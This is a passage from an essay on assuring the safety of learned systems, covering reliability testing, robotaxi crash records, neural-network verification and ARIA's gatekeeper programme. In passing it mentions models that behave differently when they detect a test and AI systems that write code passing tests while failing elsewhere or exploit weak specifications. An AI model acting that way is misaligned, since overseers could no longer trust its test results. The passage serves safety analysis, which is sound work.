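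Bloomfield and Rushby use a rule of thumb, based on results like this, that when prior assurance is strong, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Little of the confidence in this example comes from the test, which added about one percentage point to the engineers' initial 95%. The test is useful mainly because a failure would have proved them wrong.

Confidence in a system before it enters service can be misplaced. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a one-in-a-hundred chance. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where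 assessments before operation were badly wrong.

Airlines also introduce a new aircraft gradually, which lets engineers check their confidence as they go. A fleet may need assurance for a billion hours over its life, but in its first year a few aircraft might fly only 100,000 hours. By the tenfold rule, 10,000 hours of testing can support that. If the year passes without a failure, those 100,000 hours can support the next million. Safety engineers call this bootstrapping. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops it into a method for deciding how fast to expand a new system's use while keeping the risk acceptable.

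Early passengers accept a higher estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical because the estimated risk is low enough at every stage. They report that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, accepts the argument when it starts from justified prior confidence but rejects it when it starts from testing alone.

### When nobody understands the component

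Engineers can still run a trained model for *n* hours, and a company can still release it gradually, but the step of establishing prior confidence fails. No one can review the model's design and conclude that it probably has no dangerous faults, because its numbers contain no design reasoning to check. In the example above, if confidence before the test falls from 95% to 50%, the same failure-free test supports a 60% chance of another 10*n* hours without failure, instead of 96%. If it falls to 10%, the chance is 16%. Gradual release then exposes the first users to a risk that nobody has bounded, which is the version Koopman rejects.

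Developers might instead base their prior confidence on their record, arguing that their last ten models were safe and that the same team built the new one in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone with no other information, the chance of success after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten safe models give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of being safe. This leaves an 8% chance that it is unsafe, nearly as large as the bad share in Strigini's airliner example. The calculation also assumes that the new model is like the old ones, but developers usually release a new model because it can do more.

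In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a way to get evidence from the model itself. They estimate how often each kind of input occurs in use, test how often small changes to such inputs lead to wrong answers, and combine the two into a probability of error per random input. They tried the method on underwater and ground robots. It gives a better-founded estimate than accuracy on a test set, but the estimate still comes from samples and depends on how often each kind of scene occurs, which is difficult to know.

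Zhao and colleagues consider the parts of a self-driving car that do not learn a more promising source of confidence in its safety. Engineers might be able to use conventional methods to verify a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop, and confidence in that subsystem could support confidence in the whole car. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommended, for software written by people, designing the plant so that it does not need ultra-reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection as well.

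### A billion replies a day

Testing a language model is much faster than flight-testing an aircraft, because a reply takes seconds and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. By the 3/*p* formula, three million replies without a harmful one support a rate below one in a million, with 95% confidence. But a service that gives a billion replies a day could meet that bound and still produce almost a thousand harmful replies daily.

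How much this matters depends on the harm. A thousand rude replies are much less serious than a thousand sets of wrong instructions for a medicine, which could kill people. To support a claim of fewer than one harmful reply a day, the developer would need three billion replies with no harmful ones among them, which is about three days of traffic. A large company could generate that many.

But people cannot read three billion replies, so an automatic judge has to assess them. If the judge catches only half of the harmful replies, a clean result on three million replies supports a rate below two in a million, instead of one in a million. If the judge also wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand, it will flag about three million of the three billion, and people will have to check those to find out whether any are harmful.

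Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and how success was judged had become more important. They also denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can establish, although other writers had credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and the evidence that people can collect about it.

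### Looking for failures where they are likely

Engineers learn little from most random tests, because a fairly good system passes nearly all of them. They can test more efficiently by choosing dangerous conditions far more often than they occur in use, then correcting for the imbalance. If fog is a hundred times as common in the tests as on the road, each failure in fog counts as one hundredth of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling. In general, if a situation *s* occurs with probability *P*(*s*) in use and *Q*(*s*) in testing, each failure in that situation has a weight of *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*).

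Dietterich describes a search algorithm that chose test cases for a system that detects runways. The algorithm explored likely conditions where little was known about the detector's performance, tested the edges of regions where the detector failed, and sampled inside those regions. The detector failed in 57.2% of these test cases, about 95 times the 0.6% rate for cases chosen at random. After weighting, the estimated failure rate was 0.58%, close to the random figure.

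The agreement is good evidence that the method works at that failure rate. At a rate of one in a billion, nobody could run enough random tests to check the method. The estimate omits any dangerous region that the search never visits, and the weights are only as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of how often each condition occurs. Weather records can help engineers estimate how often fog occurs, but it is much harder to estimate how often people will phrase a dangerous request to a language model in a particular way.

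### Reliability apart from accuracy

Average accuracy doesn't show how failures are distributed. This matters especially for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, such as repairing software or booking a trip. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their attempts at 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten, while the second has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task. If testers run each task eight times, the first agent will complete 90 tasks on all eight attempts, but the second will do so for only about 43 on average, because 0.9⁸ is about 0.43.

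If an agent always fails the same ten tasks, a company could learn which ones they are and give them to a person. It can't do this for an agent that fails unpredictably. Long tasks make the problem worse. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Testers can distinguish the two kinds of agent by repeating each task and reporting the share of tasks the agent completes on every attempt, alongside its average success rate.

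They also need to record what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that watches a self-driving car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. In the paper's example, the monitor gets four of 50,000 decisions wrong, an accuracy of 99.992%, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. The paper shows that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors use them cautiously.

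The better log is also difficult to get. When the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the braking, usually in a simulator. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculations that this reconstruction is right.

### What every estimate assumes

All of these estimates need tests that represent real use. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the tests must be drawn at random from the mix of situations the system will meet, and that using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. Even a very large collection of hard exam questions is not such a sample. Attackers do not follow the mix either, since they look for the rare input that works. A model that can detect a test may also behave differently during it.

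The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer than 108,000 trials. A thousand rewordings of one question to a chatbot have the same problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. If the assessor also doubts that the tests are independent, confidence in the system still rises with each test passed, but it levels off short of certainty no matter how many tests the system passes.

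Finally, test results are evidence of future safety only if the system and its operating conditions stay much the same. In a mailing-list exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended RAND's conclusion about test mileage but pointed out that it assumes the car and patterns of driving don't change. Developers of learned systems break this assumption whenever they retrain a model or release it in a new city, and strictly, they should then start counting test miles again from zero.

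Engineers can reuse some of the old evidence if they have grounds to think the new conditions are no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to an area where adverse situations make up 9% of driving instead of 14%. The engineers start with 80% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal, a failure rate of one in 10,000. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, conservative inference gives 84% confidence in the failure rate they require. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises this to about 90%, and further driving there would add very little.

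## What has the record of self-driving cars shown?

Self-driving taxis have now driven far enough for engineers to count real crashes as well as calculate how many miles a test would need. They use machine learning to recognise what is around them and are the largest public trial of learned components in a job where mistakes can kill. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

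### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Kind of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
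| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Waymo estimates human drivers' crash rate from police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates. The estimate includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Some districts are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights each district by how much its own cars drive there.

Federal researchers estimate that 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward. This correction makes Waymo look slightly better. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries.

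Human drivers also tend to have older cars. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) warn of a "risk subsidy", in which the safety gained from a new car's automatic emergency braking could hide a computer driver that is worse than a person. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

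The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Until June 2025, American regulators required robotaxi companies to report even trivial bumps. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

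The two analyses differ more in individual cities. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while the rates in the IIHS study imply about 76% fewer. Waymo's estimate of the human injury rate there is five times the IIHS figure, partly because Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS study used the whole urban area. Both analyses find fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the comparison group.

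Almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The IIHS researchers also limit their conclusion to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish that data.

### What the data can say about deaths

The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. At the human rate in their data, there would have been about one. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had roughly a one in three chance of the same result.

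At the same human rate, drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had been in only two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it groups deaths with serious injuries. Koopman agrees in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no company has enough data.

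Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but it depends on the company's own simulator and on crashes that human drivers caused, and robotaxis may have fatal crashes of a different kind.

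Koopman and Widen are particularly concerned about failures that affect many cars at once. A drunk driver endangers the people near one car, but a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before the company withdraws it. Waymo's totals also combine many software versions, so they are a better measure of the fleet's past record than of the version on the road today.

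### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the event from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable state that a self-driving car should reach when something has gone wrong. Its software had lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were partly in view of one of the car's cameras, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

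The software lost track of her, which was a component failure, but the car's intended behaviour was also wrong. A car that has just hit a pedestrian should not move until someone knows where that person is, however good its cameras are. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests waiting for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to move. The instruction to pull over resembles the one at the English chemical reactor, where engineers also chose a response because it seemed safe, without considering the situation in which it would do harm.

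Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but its crisis team did not work it out until early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer the information to regulators. The investigators blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things. Cruise ended driverless operations that month, and the IIHS researchers list the crash as one of two that were enough to shut down self-driving programmes. The other was in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

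### School buses and a school zone

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for one. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 similar cases, according to Michigan Public (2025).

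In December, Waymo announced a recall to stop its robotaxis from illegally passing school buses. The recall was a software update covering 3,067 vehicles, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Texas authorities had asked the company to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were enough.

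On the morning of 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's preliminary findings, reported by Land Line, show that the car drove on while the bus's arms were still extended, after a remote assistant in Michigan replied "No". The car hit nobody. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

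A person's mistake contributed to the January incident, but the design was also at fault if a single wrong answer could send a car past a school bus with its stop arms out. The public documents do not show whether, in the other incidents, the software failed to recognise the buses or recognised them and made the wrong decision. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years.

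Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, including the Waymo, and Austin's schools have recorded thousands of violations in a school year, nearly all by people. These counts don't show who is worse, because they leave out how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. However, a company that learns of a fault in its software can expect other cars with the same software to repeat it. Crash statistics would not have revealed this fault, because they don't include cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone.

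Later in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB has video from the car and from a school surveillance camera but has not published a finding on the cause. Until it does, people outside the investigation can't tell whether a component failed or the car drove as intended, or what Waymo should change.

Investigators can judge such a crash by how the car responded to the danger or by how it was driving beforehand. Waymo compares its software with an imaginary driver who is sober and watching the danger. Koopman objects that this comparison starts only when the danger is visible, whereas a careful driver near a school slows down before any child appears. A robotaxi could brake faster than any person and still have been going too fast for the street.

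### Koopman's definition of safety

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, want to change what engineers mean by safety. They say car makers usually list hazards and reduce each risk to a reasonable level, while robotaxi companies advertise a lower crash rate than human drivers. Neither approach deals well with a robotaxi that stops in the road because it cannot handle a situation. Stopping avoids a crash but may block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work.

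They propose that a system has acceptable safety only if it meets every one of a set of constraints. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on measure different kinds of harm or misconduct, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the limits that society sets, a design must satisfy

*c*₁ ≤ *t*₁, *c*₂ ≤ *t*₂, …, *c*ₙ ≤ *t*ₙ

A very low *c*₁ cannot make up for a *c*₂ above its limit. Koopman compares this to surviving in a sealed room, where extra air does not help someone who has run out of water.

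Under Koopman's constraints, robotaxis must crash no more often than human drivers in similar conditions. They must not drive recklessly or shift risk onto an identifiable group such as pedestrians or children, and they must obey traffic law unless there is a good reason not to. They must also avoid crashes that a competent professional driver would avoid, even when somebody else is to blame.

Koopman's main argument is a thought experiment. Suppose self-driving cars replaced all human drivers in the United States and road deaths fell from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed was a child on a crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that had run a red light. He thinks the public would rightly reject this despite the lives saved. He and Widen add that courts already reason this way about people, since a driver who has saved a thousand lives is still guilty of killing someone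 through recklessness.

Waymo's record is good on some of these constraints. Its figures show large reductions in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, so there is no sign that it has made passengers safer at their expense. The IIHS study is less clear about cyclists, because it found only three crashes involving them. In the school bus incidents, though, Waymo's cars broke the law and put children at risk, and the incidents continued after the recall. By Koopman's standard, Waymo was not acceptably safe near school buses, regardless of its average safety record.

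### The case for counting casualties

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, gives the opposing view in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, saying that people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin calculated that Waymo had 91% fewer serious crashes over nearly 100 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) treats his analysis as evidence of a public health breakthrough.

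On this view, strict tests can also lead to injuries and deaths. By Waymo's figures, if regulators had kept its cars off the road and people had driven those 271.3 million miles, there would have been 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

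The argument is strong where the safety gain is well established, as it now is for injuries in Waymo's cities. It is weaker for a new company, because nobody knows whether its cars are slightly safer than human drivers until they have driven many miles. Supporters of Cruise could have made the same argument shortly before its crash. Koopman and Widen estimated that robotaxi companies were each claiming perhaps one to three million miles at about that time, far too few to judge how often their cars would cause deaths.

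The two sides also conflict less often than the thought experiment suggests. Austin's schools did not need Waymo to withdraw its fleet, because the company could have kept its cars away from schools while buses were loading and still prevented most of the injuries it prevents now. Koopman sees no reason to delay an imperfect system once it meets every constraint. A real conflict would arise if a company could reduce total deaths only by killing more pedestrians. Engineers could use crash data to measure that trade-off, but not to decide whether it is fair.

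### Why this may not transfer to general-purpose AI

Waymo's safety record reflects a whole system, and the learned components are only one part of it. The cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). In the years the IIHS researchers studied, the cars stayed off freeways when driverless. Remote staff help when the software encounters something unusual, and Waymo reviews each new software version before release. Waymo expanded gradually, from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024. The record supports the claim that learned components can achieve strong average safety with this much conventional engineering around them.

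Driving also provides unusually good evidence about safety. A fleet repeats much the same task on the same streets, so its past crash rate is a reasonable guide to its future one. Crashes are easy to notice, companies must report them, and police records show how often human drivers crash.

A general-purpose language model has few of these advantages. One user may ask it about a medicine and the next may have it rewrite a company's payroll software, so its operational design domain has no clear boundary. A person who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with the illness that results, and there is no equivalent of police crash records for the mistakes of human advisers. A hospital that used a model only to draft discharge letters could come closer to Waymo's position, because staff could check the letters and compare the model's error rate with doctors'.

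Waymo can also learn from its failures because a single car crash harms only a few people. Its engineers have corrected some of the cars' behaviour after incidents on public roads. The Air Force called this approach "fly-fix-fly" and had to abandon it for nuclear missiles. It would be equally unsuitable for any AI system that could cause a catastrophe in a single failure.

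## Can mathematical proof take the place of testing?

When a single failure could be catastrophic, engineers want a guarantee before anyone uses the system. For ordinary software, formal verification can provide one by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including inputs no tester would think to try.

Nobody can test a sorting program on every list of numbers, but a proof can follow what the program's few lines do to an arbitrary list. The engineer first has to define "sorted". If the specification requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof of that program's correctness would be valid. The engineer also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

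The method works on real machines. From 2012 to 2017, the HACMS programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, produced formally verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter. Teams of expert attackers could not break it, according to SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

### Proofs about neural networks

A trained network is a program too, and its steps are simple arithmetic, so mathematicians can reason about it. The difficulty is finding something to prove. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so researchers usually settle for a weaker property called local robustness. They take one picture *x* that the network labels correctly, choose a small distance *ε*, and try to prove that

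for every picture *x′* with |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* at every colour value *i*, the network gives *x′* the same label as *x*.

Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With *ε* = 2/255, every value may shift by up to two steps, a change people would hardly notice.

A verifier, the program that searches for such a proof, usually starts by calculating bounds on each unit's output. Many networks consist largely of units that add up weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose an input *x* can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, one unit computes *a* = max(0, *x*), another computes *b* = max(0, −*x*), and the network outputs *a* + *b*. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate bounds gives 2, which is too high to prove the limit. But the two units are never positive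 at the same time. If the verifier treats *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0 as separate cases, one unit is zero in each, so the bound falls to 1 and the proof succeeds.

Every such split can double the number of cases. The small ACAS-Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 units each, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers tighten the bounds first so that they need few splits.

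ACAS-Xu also shows that proofs can cover more than tiny changes to one input. Its networks take only five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers can state properties in terms of the encounter. Guy Katz and colleagues published ten such properties in 2017. One requires that a network never advise "clear" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the original proofs took days, but an annual competition now allows about two minutes for each.

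In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The competing teams voted on which problems to include, so this rate doesn't carry over to networks in general.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, but only 18 of the problems used it, and some of those let just a single pixel vary. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to verify. The two in the competition's image-recognition test had about 70,000 parameters each, compared with billions in large language models, because the researchers who proposed the test had deliberately made them shallow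 and narrow. The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that these verification methods do not scale to large, deep networks, so engineers must rely on testing for those networks.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One of the competition's problem sets used networks trained to be provably robust. One of these networks correctly labelled 83.5% of the pictures in a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and the verifier could prove robustness at *ε* = 2/255 for 66.0%. When the developers trained the same design for *ε* = 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

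Robustness is also a weak property. A network that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust. Nor does the proof cover a pedestrian who puts on a different coat, which changes the picture by far more than 8/255. The 66.0% is a proportion of the test pictures, so applying it to new pictures gives a statistical estimate that depends on how well the test pictures resemble real use. Engineers could run the verifier on every new picture, but across the six networks in this problem set it failed to finish within 1,000 seconds for 5% of pictures, which is too long for use in a car.

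Verifiers have bugs as well. One of the stronger tools in the competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof may not hold for the running network in borderline cases. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

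David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way around the size limit in *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024). Under their scheme, engineers prove that whatever the network proposes to do is acceptable, without having to explain how the network works. To see the scheme's three parts, suppose an AI system schedules power stations for the next day.

Engineers first write a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect everything that matters. For a power grid, it would include how fast each station can change its output, how much current each line can carry and how far demand might stray from the forecast. Some uncertainties have known probabilities. For others, the model can only give a range of probabilities, because nobody has grounds for choosing one within it.

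The second part is a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes in the model's terms. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to the system doing nothing. For the grid, engineers might require that a schedule raise the chance of a blackout by no more than one in a million.

The AI system then submits a schedule with a certificate, a mathematical argument that the schedule meets the specification if the model is right. A verifier checks the certificate. If it is valid, the schedule goes ahead; otherwise, the grid falls back on a simpler conventional method. The AI system can be arbitrarily large and opaque because nobody has to trust it. The same check can approve a whole control program instead of a single action.

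The scheme depends on certificates being much easier to check than to find. For example, we can prove that a ball rolling in a bowl will settle at the bottom by showing that its energy keeps falling until it is at rest, without tracing every possible path. A similar quantity for a power grid may be very hard to find, but researchers can train a neural network to propose one and then check the proposal mathematically.

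### How ARIA's programme changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, backed these ideas with £59 million and made Dalrymple the director of its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024. The plan had three tracks. Mathematicians would develop a language for models, specifications and certificates. A machine-learning team would receive £18 million to build the AI that used it. Other teams would apply the result, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page calls a "gatekeeper", to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported in April 2025 that ARIA had chosen nine teams for this track.

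ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track that autumn. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to buy, so the money went to the mathematical tools instead.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, although existing projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA explains on its current *Safeguarded AI* page that it had hoped the programme would show a safer way to release powerful AI than general-purpose chat. It had assumed that companies might keep high-risk models off the open market, but they had not. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in her revised thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers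 had become less likely. The programme turned to cybersecurity and has since given £22 million to eight projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that confines AI agents.

ARIA's programme has moved from proving that an AI system's actions are safe to proving that software, often written with AI's help, is correct. ARIA had practical reasons for the change, and nobody had shown that the mathematics was wrong. But ARIA will not run the large trial it had planned to test the original claim that a gatekeeper could make a frontier model safe to put in charge of part of a power grid.

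### Objections to guaranteed safety

Bloomfield and Rushby call the guaranteed-safety proposals "speculative". They think engineers cannot currently understand AI components well enough to show that they are free of faults. This is a strong objection to proofs about a network's internals, but a weaker one to a gatekeeper, which checks what the network proposes regardless of how the network produced it. The main risk with a gatekeeper is that its model or specification is wrong.

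A model of the world can leave out something important. Shaw recalls visiting a chemical company that had just built a central control room with data from the whole plant. The room gave managers less control than they expected, because experienced operators had been walking around the plant and noticing trouble by a new smell or a changed sound. Nobody had recorded those signals, so a model built from the plant's data would have left them out.

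Supporters reply that a model does not have to predict exactly what will happen, so long as it allows for everything that might. ARIA's mathematicians are working on models that deliberately allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. Ammann's thesis also includes a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model and raises an alarm when they disagree. Both ideas help, but each has limits. A grid model in which any number of power stations can fail at once covers every combination of failures, but no schedule could be proved safe under it. A monitor helps only if there is time to react and something safe to fall back on. Power grids and warehouses often meet these conditions. An AI system that gives medical advice to millions of people may not, because the harm can come long after the conversation and outside anything the monitor observes.

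Writing the specification is a different problem. The National Academies committee points out that it is unclear how to state formally even that a picture contains a car, and "harm" is much harder to define. Ammann's thesis treats this partly as a matter for social science. It calls for software that helps people put their requirements into words, and for procedures that help groups with different interests agree on acceptable risks. Such procedures could settle how much blackout risk a city will accept, but they work less well where people can't say what they want to avoid until they see an example.

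The two sides largely agree that every guarantee also rests on its assumptions. Ammann writes that as proofs grow, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She sees this as an advantage because people can examine a few pages of specification more carefully than a million lines of code. The argument is convincing when the specification is much shorter than the system, but it fails if an accurate description of the world would also take a million lines.

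ARIA does not expect proof to replace testing. Its call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out an eight-week cycle in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and independent attackers then spend a week trying to break it. According to the call, testing is still needed because a specification may be incomplete, the designers may have overlooked a line of attack, and the hardware or other software underneath may not behave as the proof assumes. Proofs about code also cannot stop a criminal from tricking an employee into revealing a password. The call estimates that attacks purely on software and hardware account for only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

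### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, the labor involved was enough to rule out formal verification for most software. ARIA's call gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler, needed about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years of work.

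AI can now write proofs that a computer can check. According to SoTA Letters, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. ARIA's call cites a 2025 test in which language models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean. According to Ammann's letter for SoTA, a team used general-purpose AI in early 2026 to rewrite in Lean a compression library called zlib, which is found in almost every computer. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

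Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a small core program checks each step mechanically. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests. An AI system can write code that passes the tests and fails in all other cases, but a proof has to cover every case. The AI can still exploit a weak specification, as the program that returns an empty list does.

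Making proofs easier to produce helps most with small, conventional pieces of software that have a precise job. One example is a guard, a separate component that checks a less trusted component as it runs and blocks or replaces its unsafe outputs. At seL4's rate, verifying a guard of 2,000 lines would take almost six person-years. If AI finds the proof, most of the remaining human work is writing the specification and making sure it is the right one.

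Stating exactly what software must do has not become easier in the same way. An Olympiad problem tells the solver in a few lines exactly what to prove, but software rarely comes with such a statement. Even the zlib theorem doesn't require the program to make any file smaller, which its users want. The software in the English chemical reactor followed a misread requirement. A formal proof could show that such software meets its specification, and the reactor could still release its contents.

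The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) warns that investment in formal methods does not improve AI security by default, and that somebody has to direct the proof tools at AI security problems.

### A robot arm and an assistant

Suppose a learned model controls a robot arm in a factory, and the arm must never enter a zone where people work. Engineers can state this requirement exactly. If *d* is the distance from the tip of the arm to the edge of the zone, *d* must never fall below zero.

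They put a guard between the model and the motors. If the tip is moving towards the zone at speed *v* and the brakes slow it by at least *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The guard therefore keeps the following condition true:

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*)

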